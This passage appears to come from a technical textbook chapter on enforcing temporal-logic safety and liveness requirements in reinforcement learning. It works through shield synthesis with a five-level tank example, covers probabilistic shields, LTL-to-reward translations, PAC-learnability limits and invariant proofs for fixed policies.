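Agent-C also checks only the current call. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every support ticket within three calls of opening it. Agent-C permits the agent to open a ticket, but if the closing tool then fails three times, no permitted call is left. To avoid this, Agent-C would have to check, before letting the agent open the ticket, what the environment might do afterward.

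## Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and its environment responds with a new state and a number called a reward. The agent looks by trial and error for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected total reward.

Some of the actions a reinforcement learning agent tries may be dangerous, and a monitor can report the danger too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The formula "the car never goes over the edge" has no bad prefix until the car is over the edge. The formula contains no information about brakes, so it allows a car at full speed to stop dead one metre from the edge. A real car has to slow down much earlier. Agent-C had the same problem with the support ticket.

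To prevent such violations, a program needs a model of what the environment can do, and it has to determine in advance the states from which a violation can no longer be prevented. A shield is a component that does this and then restricts or replaces the agent's actions.

### From a formula to a list of allowed actions

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for digital hardware. One example is a traffic-light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The controller may be too complicated to verify, but a small shield on its output can still guarantee that the two roads never have green at the same time, and it changes the output only when necessary.

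Hardware must produce an output at every clock tick, so this shield cannot halt the system or hold actions back, as Schneider's mechanisms and edit automata do. It also has to guess which output the controller should have produced. If the farm road has green and the controller wrongly turns the highway green too, the correct output might have been green for the farm road alone or red for both. The shield tracks both possibilities, using a form of the subset construction, until later outputs show which one fits. Bloem and colleagues also allow the shield to deviate from the controller for at most k steps in a row after a violation. If a second violation occurs during that time, the shield still enforces the properties but no longer tries to keep its changes small.

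Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to learning agents. Their construction has five steps.

1. **Translate the safety formula into a deterministic automaton.** As with the bad-prefix monitor, one state stands for "violated". At each step the automaton reads the agent's action and a label, which records the facts about the environment that the formula mentions.
2. **Describe the environment with a second automaton.** This abstraction specifies which labels can follow which actions. It must allow everything the real environment can do, and it may allow more. It needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to the formula.
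3. **Combine the two into a game.** A state of the game is a pair of automaton states. The agent chooses an action, the environment chooses one of the outcomes that the abstraction allows, and the agent loses if the formula's automaton ever reaches "violated". This is called a safety game.
4. **Remove the losing states.** We first remove the violated states. We then remove any state in which every action has at least one possible outcome among the states already removed, and repeat this until nothing changes. The states that remain form the winning region.
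5. **List the allowed actions.** In each remaining state, these are the actions whose possible outcomes all remain.

Every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action, because step 4 removes any state without one. An agent that chooses only allowed actions therefore never leaves the region. The shield also blocks no more than it must. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every blocked action, there is an environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far in which the action creates a real chance of a violation, whatever the agent does later.

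### A tank with five levels

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a hot-water tank, and a smaller version is easy to work out by hand. The level of the water must stay between 1 and 5. At each step the agent sets the valve, and then the level changes. An open valve adds 1 or 2, a closed one removes 0 or 1, and the agent cannot control which. To protect the valve, each new setting has to last at least two steps. With o for "the valve is open", the requirement is

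G(1 ≤ level ≤ 5) ∧ G((¬o ∧ Xo) → XXo) ∧ G((o ∧ X¬o) → XX¬o).

This is a Safety-LTL formula if we treat "1 ≤ level ≤ 5" as a proposition. Its automaton must record whether the valve is open or closed and whether the agent changed it at the last step. With five levels, this gives 20 game states plus the violated ones.

The first round of removal finds three losing states:

- If the agent has just closed the valve and the level is 1, the valve must stay closed, and the level may fall to 0.
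- If the agent has just opened the valve and the level is 4, the valve must stay open, and the level may rise to 6.
- If the agent has just opened the valve and the level is 5, the level will rise to 6 or 7.

Opening a closed valve at level n leads to a just-opened valve at level n + 1 or n + 2. Both states remain only if n + 2 ≤ 3, so the agent may open the valve only at level 1. It must open the valve there, because the level could fall to 0 if the valve stayed closed. Closing an open valve at level n leads to a just-closed valve at level n or n − 1. Both states remain only if n − 1 ≥ 2, so the agent may close the valve only at level 3 or above. Keeping the valve open is safe only up to level 3, because the level may rise by 2.

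| Valve | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, may change | open it | keep closed | keep closed | keep closed | keep closed |
| Just closed | removed | keep closed | keep closed | keep closed | keep closed |
| Open, may change | keep open | keep open | either | close it | close it |
| Just opened | keep open | keep open | keep open | removed | removed |

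All 17 remaining states have an allowed action, so a second round removes nothing and this table is the shield. Unlike the shield, a rule that checks only the next step would let the agent open the valve at level 3, because the next level would be 4 or 5. The valve would then have to stay open for another step, and the tank could overflow.

The agent has a real choice only when the level is 3 and the valve is open and free to change. The limits leave no margin. If the agent opens the valve at level 1, the level can reach 3 after one step and 5 after two.

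If we lower the maximum level to 4, the removal continues until no states are left. The state with a closed valve at level 1 is now losing, because opening the valve may lead to an overflow and leaving it closed may empty the tank. The environment can drain a closed tank from any higher level down to 1, so every state with a closed valve is losing. Every state with an open valve is losing too, because the agent must eventually close the valve. No shield exists for this tank, although this isn't apparent from the formula alone.

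The original tank holds 100 litres, and a new valve setting lasts three seconds. Its game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could raise the level from 94 to 100, which would violate the formula.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can give the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses, or it can check the chosen action afterwards and replace it if necessary. In the 2025 survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bettina Könighofer and others compare the two designs.

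Placing the shield before the agent's choice is simple if the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions. Versions of two widely used algorithms, deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation, accept such a list. The agent then chooses among the safe actions itself, and the reward it receives is for the action it chose.

A shield placed after the choice works with any agent, including one that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. It is harder to decide what the agent should learn when the shield replaces its action. If the agent credits the reward to the action it proposed, it may come to prefer an unsafe action because the shield always replaces it with a good safe one. If it penalizes the proposed action instead, it will tend to avoid that action but may still choose it. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that in both cases the shield has to stay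 in place after training. The survey recommends crediting the reward to the action carried out.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. This keeps the executed action closer to the agent's top-ranked action. The agent can also learn about several actions in a single step.

Learning algorithms known to converge to an optimal policy still converge with a shield, because the environment and the shield together behave like another environment of the same kind. This argument requires the shield's rule for replacing actions to stay fixed. The agent must generally also observe the shield's state. In the tank, for example, an agent that sees only "level 3, valve open" cannot tell whether it may close the valve, because that depends on when the valve opened.

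### How well shields work in simulation

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four kinds of simulated task. One was the Atari game Seaquest, in which the agent steers a submarine that collects divers and has limited oxygen.

| Task | What the shield enforced | Time to build the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | no crashes; at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | no violations, faster learning |
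| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | no violations, better path in one setting |
| Car driving round a block | no crashes into walls | 2 s | no crashes, faster learning |
| Seaquest | surface before oxygen runs out; don't surface early without divers | not given | no violations, similar score |
| 100-litre tank | level limits; three steps per valve setting | under 1 s | optimal policy reached sooner |

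The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. On the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected actions found the best path. Agents that proposed a single action or received penalties learned worse paths.

The shields prevent violations by construction, so the more informative result is that they did not make learning worse. Part of the faster learning on the grids comes from the ranked lists, because an agent whose three proposals are all unsafe can update its estimates for four actions at once. The shields also had very good information in these tests. The models of the grids were exact, and in Seaquest the shield read the depth and oxygen supply directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. A physical robot would have to estimate such facts from its sensors.

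The survey reports a similar result for a drone that must deliver packages while a second drone tries to collide with it. The shielded agent never crashed and needed only a fraction of the training time. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about the same reward, but only after crashing many times. But shields don't always speed up learning. The survey warns that an agent may need to experience unsafe states to understand its task, and that a strict shield can keep it from finding the best policy.

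### When some risk is unavoidable

The shields so far do not account for how likely each outcome is. If a sensor fails once in a million steps and its failure can cause a crash, the shield may have to block every action. Probabilistic shields tolerate a small risk. In the survey's version, the shield allows an action if the probability of reaching a bad state within h steps is at most ε, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterward. The step limit is needed because a fault with the same small chance at every step will almost surely happen eventually. An algorithm can compute these probabilities in time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and h.

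The survey tests this on a drone that flies between buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind pushes it off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower values of ε led to fewer crashes during training. With ε = 0, the drone flew all the way around a building and earned less reward. The shields that allowed some risk kept the drone slightly further from the walls than it flew without a shield. The drone also learned faster and earned more reward with these shields than with no shield or with ε = 0.

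The threshold limits the risk at each decision, but the total over a whole run can be higher. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example with three hazards in a row, each with a 10% chance of disaster. The agent can avoid the first two but not the third. Suppose the total risk may be at most 0.2. Taking one avoidable risk gives a total of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is acceptable, but taking both gives 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. A shield that uses only the present state allows both, because the risk still to come at the second hazard is again 0.19 and the shield keeps no record of the risk already taken.

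A shield with memory can solve this example, but Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not enough in general. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the agent enters room A or room B. Each room has one safe action and one that always leads to disaster, and the total probability of disaster may be at most 0.5. An agent that takes the bad action only in room A meets this limit, as does one that takes it only in room B. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable policy must therefore allow the bad action in both rooms. But an agent that takes it in both rooms always ends in disaster, so no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged.

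A limit on probability is hard for a shield to enforce because it applies to the whole set of runs, and the shield observes only one. Like a limit on mean response time over all runs, it is therefore not a property of traces. In room A, the right decision depends on what the agent would have done in room B. With a threshold of 0, this problem disappears because every run must be safe, and the classical shield has both guarantees.

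Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the branches the run did not take. It never blocks an acceptable policy but can let an unacceptable one through. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those branches. It guarantees that the agent's policy meets the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only the actions that a classical shield would allow. The third design starts with a strict shield and adds permissions after each training episode, provided that even the riskiest policy the new shield allows would meet the limit. These shields give the same guarantee, and in the experiments they allowed much more than the alternatives. Their main drawback is that they may need a very large collection of past runs.

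All these calculations require the transition probabilities, which are often unknown. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them while the agent explores and compute the shield from the estimates. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, do not need a complete model. They train a second predictor, called a critic, to estimate the probability that a course of action lasting many steps will finish safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer than checking one step at a time, with similar task performance.

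Model-free shielding methods need less prior knowledge, but their guarantees are weaker because early in training their estimates may be poor exactly where the agent has no experience. *ProSh* (2025), also model-free, proves that its method is safe up to the accuracy of its critic, and its theory mainly covers deterministic environments.

### Real-valued quantities

The tank has five levels only because we rounded them. A real tank's level is a real number, with infinitely many possible values. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) uses an extension of LTL in which comparisons such as "level < 5.2" replace propositions. The method converts the formula to ordinary LTL by treating each comparison as true or false, then solves the resulting finite problem. The translation must keep track of which combinations of comparisons are possible. For example, a level cannot be both below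 1 and above 5.

In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) apply shields to robots whose positions and actions are both real-valued. "Realizable" means that the shield can always find a safe action. This condition failed when we lowered the tank's limit to 4. We could trace that failure by hand because the game had only 16 states, but designers need help with larger problems. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) studies how to explain to them why a requirement has no shield.

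People may find it hard to understand why a shield blocks an action. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates decision trees that explain the shield's decision in the current state. In its experiments, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shields.

### What a safety formula saves

Each part of a shield's construction is easier if the requirement is a safety property, so it is useful to test for this first.

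If a shield enforces a safety property, its designer can determinize the automaton with the subset construction, which is simpler than Safra's. For other properties, designers often use a deterministic parity automaton, which gives each state a number and accepts a run if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

The second saving is in the time it takes to solve the game. In a safety game, the algorithm works backwards from the states where the property is violated and looks at each transition only once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the game. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses parity games and gives a worst-case running time in which the number of states is raised to a power that grows with the highest number in the parity condition.

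In a safety game, a list of allowed actions for each state can permit exactly the safe policies. No such list can permit exactly the policies that satisfy even the simple liveness requirement Fg, which says that g eventually holds. Suppose g means that an arbiter issues a grant, and the arbiter can either grant or wait at each step. It can still grant after waiting one more step, so a shield that blocks nothing unnecessarily must always allow waiting. But the arbiter can then wait forever. If the shield instead forbids waiting at the hundredth step, it also blocks an arbiter that would have granted at the next step.

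Although the game can be solved in time linear in its size, the whole construction can take a lot of computation. The automaton may be doubly exponentially larger than the formula, and the size of the game is the automaton's size multiplied by the environment model's. According to the survey, shields can handle environments with billions of states, partly because the model can leave out features that don't affect safety, but real applications may need far more.

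### Requirements beyond safety

To keep these advantages, a designer might shield only the closure of a requirement, which is always a safety property, but the resulting shield can be very weak. Suppose a patrol robot has to recharge infinitely often (GFc), and its charger is in a hall. The closure of GFc contains every trace, so the shield would block nothing. The robot could stay in the hall forever without recharging, or enter a room from which it can't return.

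Two kinds of room can prevent a robot from guaranteeing GFc. Room 1 has a door that opens only from the outside, so once the robot is inside, no possible run satisfies GFc. Room 2 has an exit that a caretaker may or may not unlock, so a robot inside might still recharge later but cannot guarantee it.

| Basis of the shield | Blocks room 1 | Blocks room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of the formula | no | no |
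| Closure of the formula, relative to the building's possible runs | yes | no |
| Game for the full requirement | yes | yes |

The second row corresponds to machine closure, which requires that some acceptable continuation always exist. A shield requires the stronger condition that the agent can bring about such a continuation whatever the environment does. Finding the states where this holds means solving the game for GFc itself.

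Keeping the agent in the winning region of this game ensures only that the robot can recharge, not that it will. The survey mentions one case where this is enough. If the agent explores at random and every allowed action always has some minimum chance of being chosen, the robot will eventually recharge with probability 1. Otherwise the shield has to push the agent to recharge at some point, and it is hard to say when, because the agent might have recharged at the next step without help.

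Anand and colleagues built shields that increase the pressure gradually. Their method handles every requirement that a Büchi automaton can recognise, which includes all of LTL. It first solves the game and marks some actions in three ways:

- **Unsafe actions** lead out of the winning region, so the agent must never take them.
- **Co-live actions** are acceptable only finitely many times.
- **Live groups** are sets of actions. If the agent is infinitely often in a state where a group offers an action, it must take some action from the group infinitely often.

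The shield then adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions. It sets the probability of an unsafe action to 0. Each time the agent takes a co-live action, the shield lowers that action's weight by γ. Each time the agent passes up a live group, the shield raises the weight of the group's actions by γ, and it resets the count once the agent takes one of them. The shield then rescales the weights to add up to 1, drops any action whose probability is at most a small threshold θ, and rescales again.

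Suppose the robot in the hall patrols with probability 0.9 and recharges with probability 0.1, and let γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After the robot has passed up the charger 10 times, the weight of recharging is 0.1 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.1, so its probability is 1.1/(0.9 + 1.1) = 0.55. After the robot has done so 170 times, the probability of patrolling is 0.9/18 = 0.05, so the shield drops patrolling and the robot has to recharge. With a smaller γ, the shield interferes less but lets the robot wait longer. A user can change γ while the robot is running.

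Anand and colleagues prove that a policy shielded in this way satisfies the requirement from anywhere in the winning region, either on every run or with probability 1, depending on how the designer models chance. Building the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Under further conditions, such as the robot always being able to get from any state to any other, a small enough γ keeps the average reward as close as we like to what it would be without the shield.

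They tested the method on 383 random grids with 5 to 13 cells per side, running each for 100,000 steps. The robot had learned to collect rewards in one region, and the shield had to make it visit another region infinitely often. They compared the shield with a simpler method that adds random moves to the policy. For a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the required region much more often. They did not compare it directly with another shield because the most similar tools were not available.

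The experiment measures how often the robot visits the region, which is probably also what a user cares about. Anand and colleagues observe that in many of these environments, a randomised policy without a shield satisfies the formula with probability 1 but visits the region extremely rarely. The formula is satisfied with or without a shield, and the practical benefit comes from γ, which does not appear in the formula. If a user needs the robot to recharge every 500 steps, it would be better to write that deadline into the formula, which makes it a safety property and allows the simpler construction.

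Another option is a restricted class of formulas that is easier to handle than full LTL. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses GR(1) ("generalized reactivity of rank 1"). Its liveness requirements have the same shape as GFr → GFg, with conditions on the environment to the left of the arrow and conditions on the system to the right. The shield can revise its specification during operation, and weakens a goal only when it would otherwise become unachievable. On a model of a mine pump and on Seaquest, agents with this shield obeyed the specification perfectly and earned close to the best possible reward.

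### When the model is wrong

These guarantees hold in the real environment only if the model includes everything that can happen there. Suppose the open valve occasionally adds 3 to the tank's level, which the model doesn't include. The shield opens the valve at level 1, the level rises to 4, and the valve has to stay open for another step, so the tank may overflow even though the agent took only allowed actions.

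In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins the game if the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. The shield then allows every action. This is reasonable as a definition of winning, but a designer would probably want a real system to switch to a fallback, such as braking or landing, when it detects that its model is wrong. The survey suggests a fallback of this kind for probabilistic shields, in case the agent is ever outside the winning region.

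The labels must also be correct. Suppose the tank's sensor reads one unit too high. When the level is 1 and the valve is closed, the shield receives a reading of 2 and blocks the agent from opening the valve. The tank may then run dry, whereas an unshielded agent might have opened the valve. According to the survey, a shield can keep the system out of states labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system recognises the object ahead.

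A designer can protect against some of these errors with a more cautious model. But if we allow for an inflow of up to 3 in the tank with five levels, the winning region becomes empty, just as it did when we lowered the limit to 4. The agent has to be able to open the valve at level 1 and leave it open for two steps, so the tank would need a maximum level of at least 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

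## Training and verifying policies against temporal formulas

A shield corrects an agent's actions from outside. A designer can instead make the formula the goal of training, or prove that a finished policy satisfies it. Training needs no model of the environment, but for most formulas no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a finite amount of training. A proof gives certainty but requires a model of the environment.

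### Turning a formula into rewards

A learning algorithm needs a reward at every step, but a formula is true or false only of a whole trace. The usual way to connect them is to run an automaton for the formula alongside the environment. We can model the environment as a finite Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Pairing its states with the automaton's states gives a larger MDP, called the product. The agent earns a reward whenever the automaton visits an accepting state.

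The obvious rule is to give a reward of 1 for each accepting visit and maximise the discounted sum. For GFp, an accepting visit is a step at which p holds. Suppose a robot first chooses between two actions. *Steady* makes p hold at every tenth step, starting at once. With probability 1/2, *Risky* makes p hold at every step; otherwise p never holds.

| Action | Probability of GFp | Discounted reward with γ = 0.99 | Average reward per step |
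|---|---|---|---|
| *Steady* | 1 | 1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 10.5 | 0.1 |
| *Risky* | 0.5 | 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 | 0.5 |

*Risky* earns almost five times as much, although it satisfies the formula half as often. A discount factor closer to 1 doesn't help, because *risky* also has the higher average. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar contrast to make the point that only the long run counts, and the frequency of accepting visits does not. ("Omega-regular" properties are those that Büchi automata recognise, and "model-free" algorithms learn without estimating the transition probabilities.)

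Their solution adds an imaginary final state, the sink. After each accepting visit, the training program moves the agent to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1, and the agent earns a reward only for reaching the sink. A run with infinitely many accepting visits reaches the sink with probability 1, however far apart the visits are. *Steady* is now worth 1 and *risky* 0.5, which are their probabilities of satisfying GFp.

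A run with only finitely many accepting visits may also reach the sink. With ζ = 0.99, a run that makes 20 accepting visits and then no more reaches it with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18. Hahn and colleagues prove that the value of a policy exceeds its true probability of success by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting visits before the run settles into a part of the product that it never leaves. If ζ is close enough to 1, this error is smaller than the gap between the best policies and all others, so maximising the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The required ζ depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory.

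In practice ζ can matter even then. One of their test models has two chains of states. The first has accepting visits along the way but none at its end, and the second has them only at its end. They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. With small ζ it assigned both chains the same value, and the resulting policy satisfied the formula only half the time. As ζ approached 1, the probability of satisfying the formula jumped to 1. A model checker with full access to the probabilities confirmed the learned values on all 21 test models, but the largest model had only 122 states.

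### Choosing the automaton

The automaton has to work without knowledge of the future, which rules out many nondeterministic ones. Deterministic Büchi automata are too weak because they cannot express FGp. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Sadigh and others were the first to use LTL as an objective for model-free learning, in 2014. They used deterministic Rabin automata, which have a list of pairs of state sets. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits one set infinitely often and the other only finitely often. Their method rewards one pair at a time.

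Hahn and colleagues show how this can fail on a grid of four cells. The robot starts in one corner and must end up resting in either of the two adjacent cells, without entering the opposite corner. It can rest or move to a random neighbour. Moving once and then resting always succeeds. But a reward for one pair is given only for resting in one particular cell. If the robot lands in the other, it earns nothing by resting, so it moves again and risks entering the forbidden corner. When both neighbours are equally likely, it succeeds with probability 2/3.

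Their own method uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which behave deterministically after a single guess. For FGp, the guess is that p will hold from now on. The agent makes this guess itself, as an extra action, and should do so once it reaches a part of the environment where it can keep p true. These automata can express every property that Büchi automata can.

### Rewards that arrive late

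With ζ = 0.99, the agent needs 100 accepting visits on average before it reaches the sink and earns anything. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, point out that training therefore needs long episodes. They replace the sink with what they call a biased discount. In one scheme of this kind, which Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the discount applies only at steps that carry a reward. If each accepting visit pays 1 − γ and multiplies later rewards by γ, then n visits earn

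(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − γⁿ.

This equals the probability of reaching the sink with ζ = γ, but the agent receives its first reward at the first visit. The right γ again depends on the unknown probabilities.

Alur and colleagues prove that discounting with one fixed factor below 1 cannot avoid this dependence, even for Fb. Suppose *direct* reaches b at the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never does. *Slow* leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to b with probability 0.01 at each step, so it eventually reaches b with probability 1. With a reward of 1 for reaching b and γ = 0.99, *direct* is worth about 0.89 and *slow* about 0.49.

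Choosing a different reward doesn't help. Any suitable reward must give a higher return for reaching b at once than for waiting forever. If rewards are bounded, discounting makes late ones negligible, so a long enough wait earns almost the same as an endless one. We can therefore make the probability of leaving the waiting room so small that *direct* earns more than *slow*, even if *direct* sometimes fails and *slow* never does. The argument holds even if the reward depends on the whole history, and a similar one works for safety formulas.

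A designer may also want the agent to earn an ordinary reward while satisfying a formula. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) gives an example in which an agent chooses a or b at each step, earns 1 for a and 0 for b, and must satisfy GFb. The agent can always earn more by postponing the next b, but it violates the formula if it does so forever, so no best policy exists. The method instead looks for a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula and earns close to the highest reward possible under that condition.

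### Average reward and learning in the limit

Average reward doesn't penalise delay. Alur and colleagues show that it can express "eventually b" and "always b" exactly, using a reward machine, which is a finite automaton that outputs a reward at each step. But a reward machine whose only input is which propositions hold cannot express GFb. To be correct, it must give a higher average reward when b always holds than when b never does. A trace on which b holds once every million steps satisfies GFb, yet its average reward can be almost the same as if b never held. Suppose the agent can choose between this trace and an action after which b holds at every step with probability 0.99 and otherwise never holds. It would choose the action, even though the action can violate GFb.

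*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024), by Alur and colleagues, shows that a reward machine tailored to the environment's states and actions can do better, for every property that a Büchi automaton recognises. The machine needs memory. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that has made its visit earns the same reward at each later step as a car that has never been there. The two cars have the same long-run average reward, although only one satisfies the requirement.

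The machine must track more than the automaton's state, because in a region where the agent can satisfy GFp, it may also be able to avoid p forever, and a reward for staying in the region would not distinguish the two. The machine therefore assigns one action to each state, so that following these actions keeps the agent in the region and makes accepting visits continue forever. It gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent follows them. If the possible transitions aren't known in advance, the machine records those seen so far and revises the assigned actions when a new transition appears. This makes the machine exponentially large, whereas it can be as small as the automaton if the possible transitions are known.

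To learn a policy that maximises average reward, the 2024 algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. In round k it uses the discount factor 1 − 1/k and seeks a policy within 1/k of the best, with an allowed failure probability of 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. Agents can therefore learn LTL objectives in the limit, but the algorithm cannot detect when it has reached that round. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues this work for tasks with no planned end.

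### What finitely many samples can guarantee

A finite-time guarantee usually requires an algorithm to be probably approximately correct (PAC). With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but must not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

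Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that reinforcement learning for an LTL formula is tractable exactly when a prefix of some fixed length always determines whether the formula holds. They call such formulas finitary. These are the formulas that express properties that are both safety and co-safety, such as "a grant within ten steps of the start".

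The proof uses two environments, each with three states, g, h and q. The agent starts in g and has two actions. In one environment, action 1 leads to h with a tiny probability c, and action 2 leads to q with the same probability. The other environment swaps the two actions. In both, the agent otherwise stays in g, and it can never leave h or q.

Suppose the formula is "eventually reach h". The best policy repeats the right action and succeeds with probability 1. But until the agent has left g at least once, the two environments look identical. The probability that N samples include no such transition is at least (1 − c)ᴺ. For c = 1/1,000,000 and N = 100,000, this is about 90%. In that case no policy is close to optimal in both environments, so in at least one of them the algorithm fails with probability at least 1/2. Its overall probability of failure there is at least (1 − c)ᴺ/2. For this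 to be at most δ, we need

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − c).

With δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples for c = 0.001 and 1.6 million for c = 1/1,000,000. No fixed number of samples is enough for every c. The bound holds even if the learner can start a simulator from any state.

Safety formulas fail in the same way. Let p hold in g and h but not in q, and consider Gp. The agent eventually leaves g with probability 1 whatever it does, so, as before, it must find the action that leads to h to satisfy Gp. Every violation of Gp shows up after finitely many steps, but no fixed number of steps is enough to rule one out. The same is true of "a grant within ten steps of every request". A deadline for each request makes the requirement simpler to shield, but an algorithm still cannot learn it with a PAC guarantee unless the requirement as a whole also ends after a fixed number of steps.

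The argument extends to every formula that is not finitary. If a formula is not a co-safety property, some repeating trace satisfies it, but after any number of repetitions the trace could still continue in a way that violates the formula. For GFp, we can use {p}, {p}, {p}, …, because switching to ∅ forever at any point violates the formula. Labelling g and h with {p} and q with ∅ turns the two environments into a counterexample. If a formula is not a safety property, some repeating trace violates it, but after any number of repetitions the trace could still continue in a way that satisfies the formula, so we label the states the other way round. If the repeating word is longer, we replace each single state with a chain of states.

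Discounted reward avoids the problem because it gives little weight to the distant future. If reaching h earns 1 and γ = 0.99, then for c = 1/1,000,000 even the right action is worth less than 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one barely reduces the expected reward. Alur and colleagues describe the difference as one of robustness. A machine that never fails and one that fails with probability 1/1,000,000 at each step have almost the same transition probabilities, but over an infinite run the first is safe with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. They also proved, independently of Yang and colleagues and at about the same time, that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications.

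Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on the two environments with values of c from 0.1 down to 0.001. As c fell, the algorithms needed many more samples to find a nearly optimal policy 90% of the time.

The result is less damaging for a system with a limited life. In the example, a tiny c makes the wrong action hard to detect, but the wrong action then takes about 1/c steps to cause a violation. If the system will run for only 10,000 steps, the finitary property "p holds for 10,000 steps" is probably closer to what the designer needs. If many copies are in use, however, even a small probability of failure in each may be unacceptable, so ε has to be small too.

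Yang and colleagues list other ways to avoid the problem. An algorithm may be given a lower limit on every nonzero transition probability, which bounds c from below. It may report whatever ε it has achieved in the time available, although that can be 1, which gives no information about the policy. Or it may optimize an approximation of the formula, as methods with a parameter such as ζ do when they fix its value in advance. For safety formulas, a shield with a correct list of possible transitions avoids the problem if the agent can prevent every violation.

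### Proving safety and liveness for a fixed policy

After training, the policy and the environment together behave like a program, so we can use the proof methods that Alpern and Schneider derived from automata. We prove safety with an invariant, and liveness with both an invariant and a decreasing measure.

The tank from the section on shields has five levels. At each step, an open valve adds 1 or 2 to the level and a closed valve removes 0 or 1. The valve must keep each new setting for at least two steps. The policy opens the valve only at level 1 and closes it as soon as it is allowed to. We want to prove that the level always stays between 1 and 5 if it starts anywhere in that range with the valve closed and free to switch.

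"The level is between 1 and 5" is true throughout, but it is not enough for the proof because it allows a state where the level is 5 and the valve has just opened. The next step from that state overflows the tank, so we need a stronger condition that excludes it.

| Valve | Possible levels | What the policy does | After the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, may change | 1 to 5 | opens it at level 1, otherwise keeps it closed | just opened at 2 or 3, or closed at 1 to 5 |
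| Just opened | 2 or 3 | keeps it open | open at 3 to 5 |
| Open, may change | 3 to 5 | closes it | just closed at 2 to 5 |
| Just closed | 2 to 5 | keeps it closed | closed at 1 to 5 |

Every entry in the last column falls within the levels allowed for that valve setting. The table is therefore an invariant, and the tank never overflows or runs dry.

This policy does not satisfy the liveness formula GFo, where o means that the valve is open. While the valve is closed, the tank may lose no water, stay at level 3 forever and never need refilling. Suppose instead that the level falls by exactly 1 at every step while the valve is closed. The level then serves as the measure, and the invariant prevents it from falling below 1. It reaches 1 after at most four steps, and the policy then opens the valve. The proof of liveness relies on both the invariant and the measure.

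If a closed valve lowers the level by 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, the level still falls by 0.1 per step on average. It takes 40 steps on average to fall from 5 to 1, and the policy satisfies GFo with probability 1. The trace that stays at level 3 forever is still possible but has probability 0.

### When the policy is a neural network

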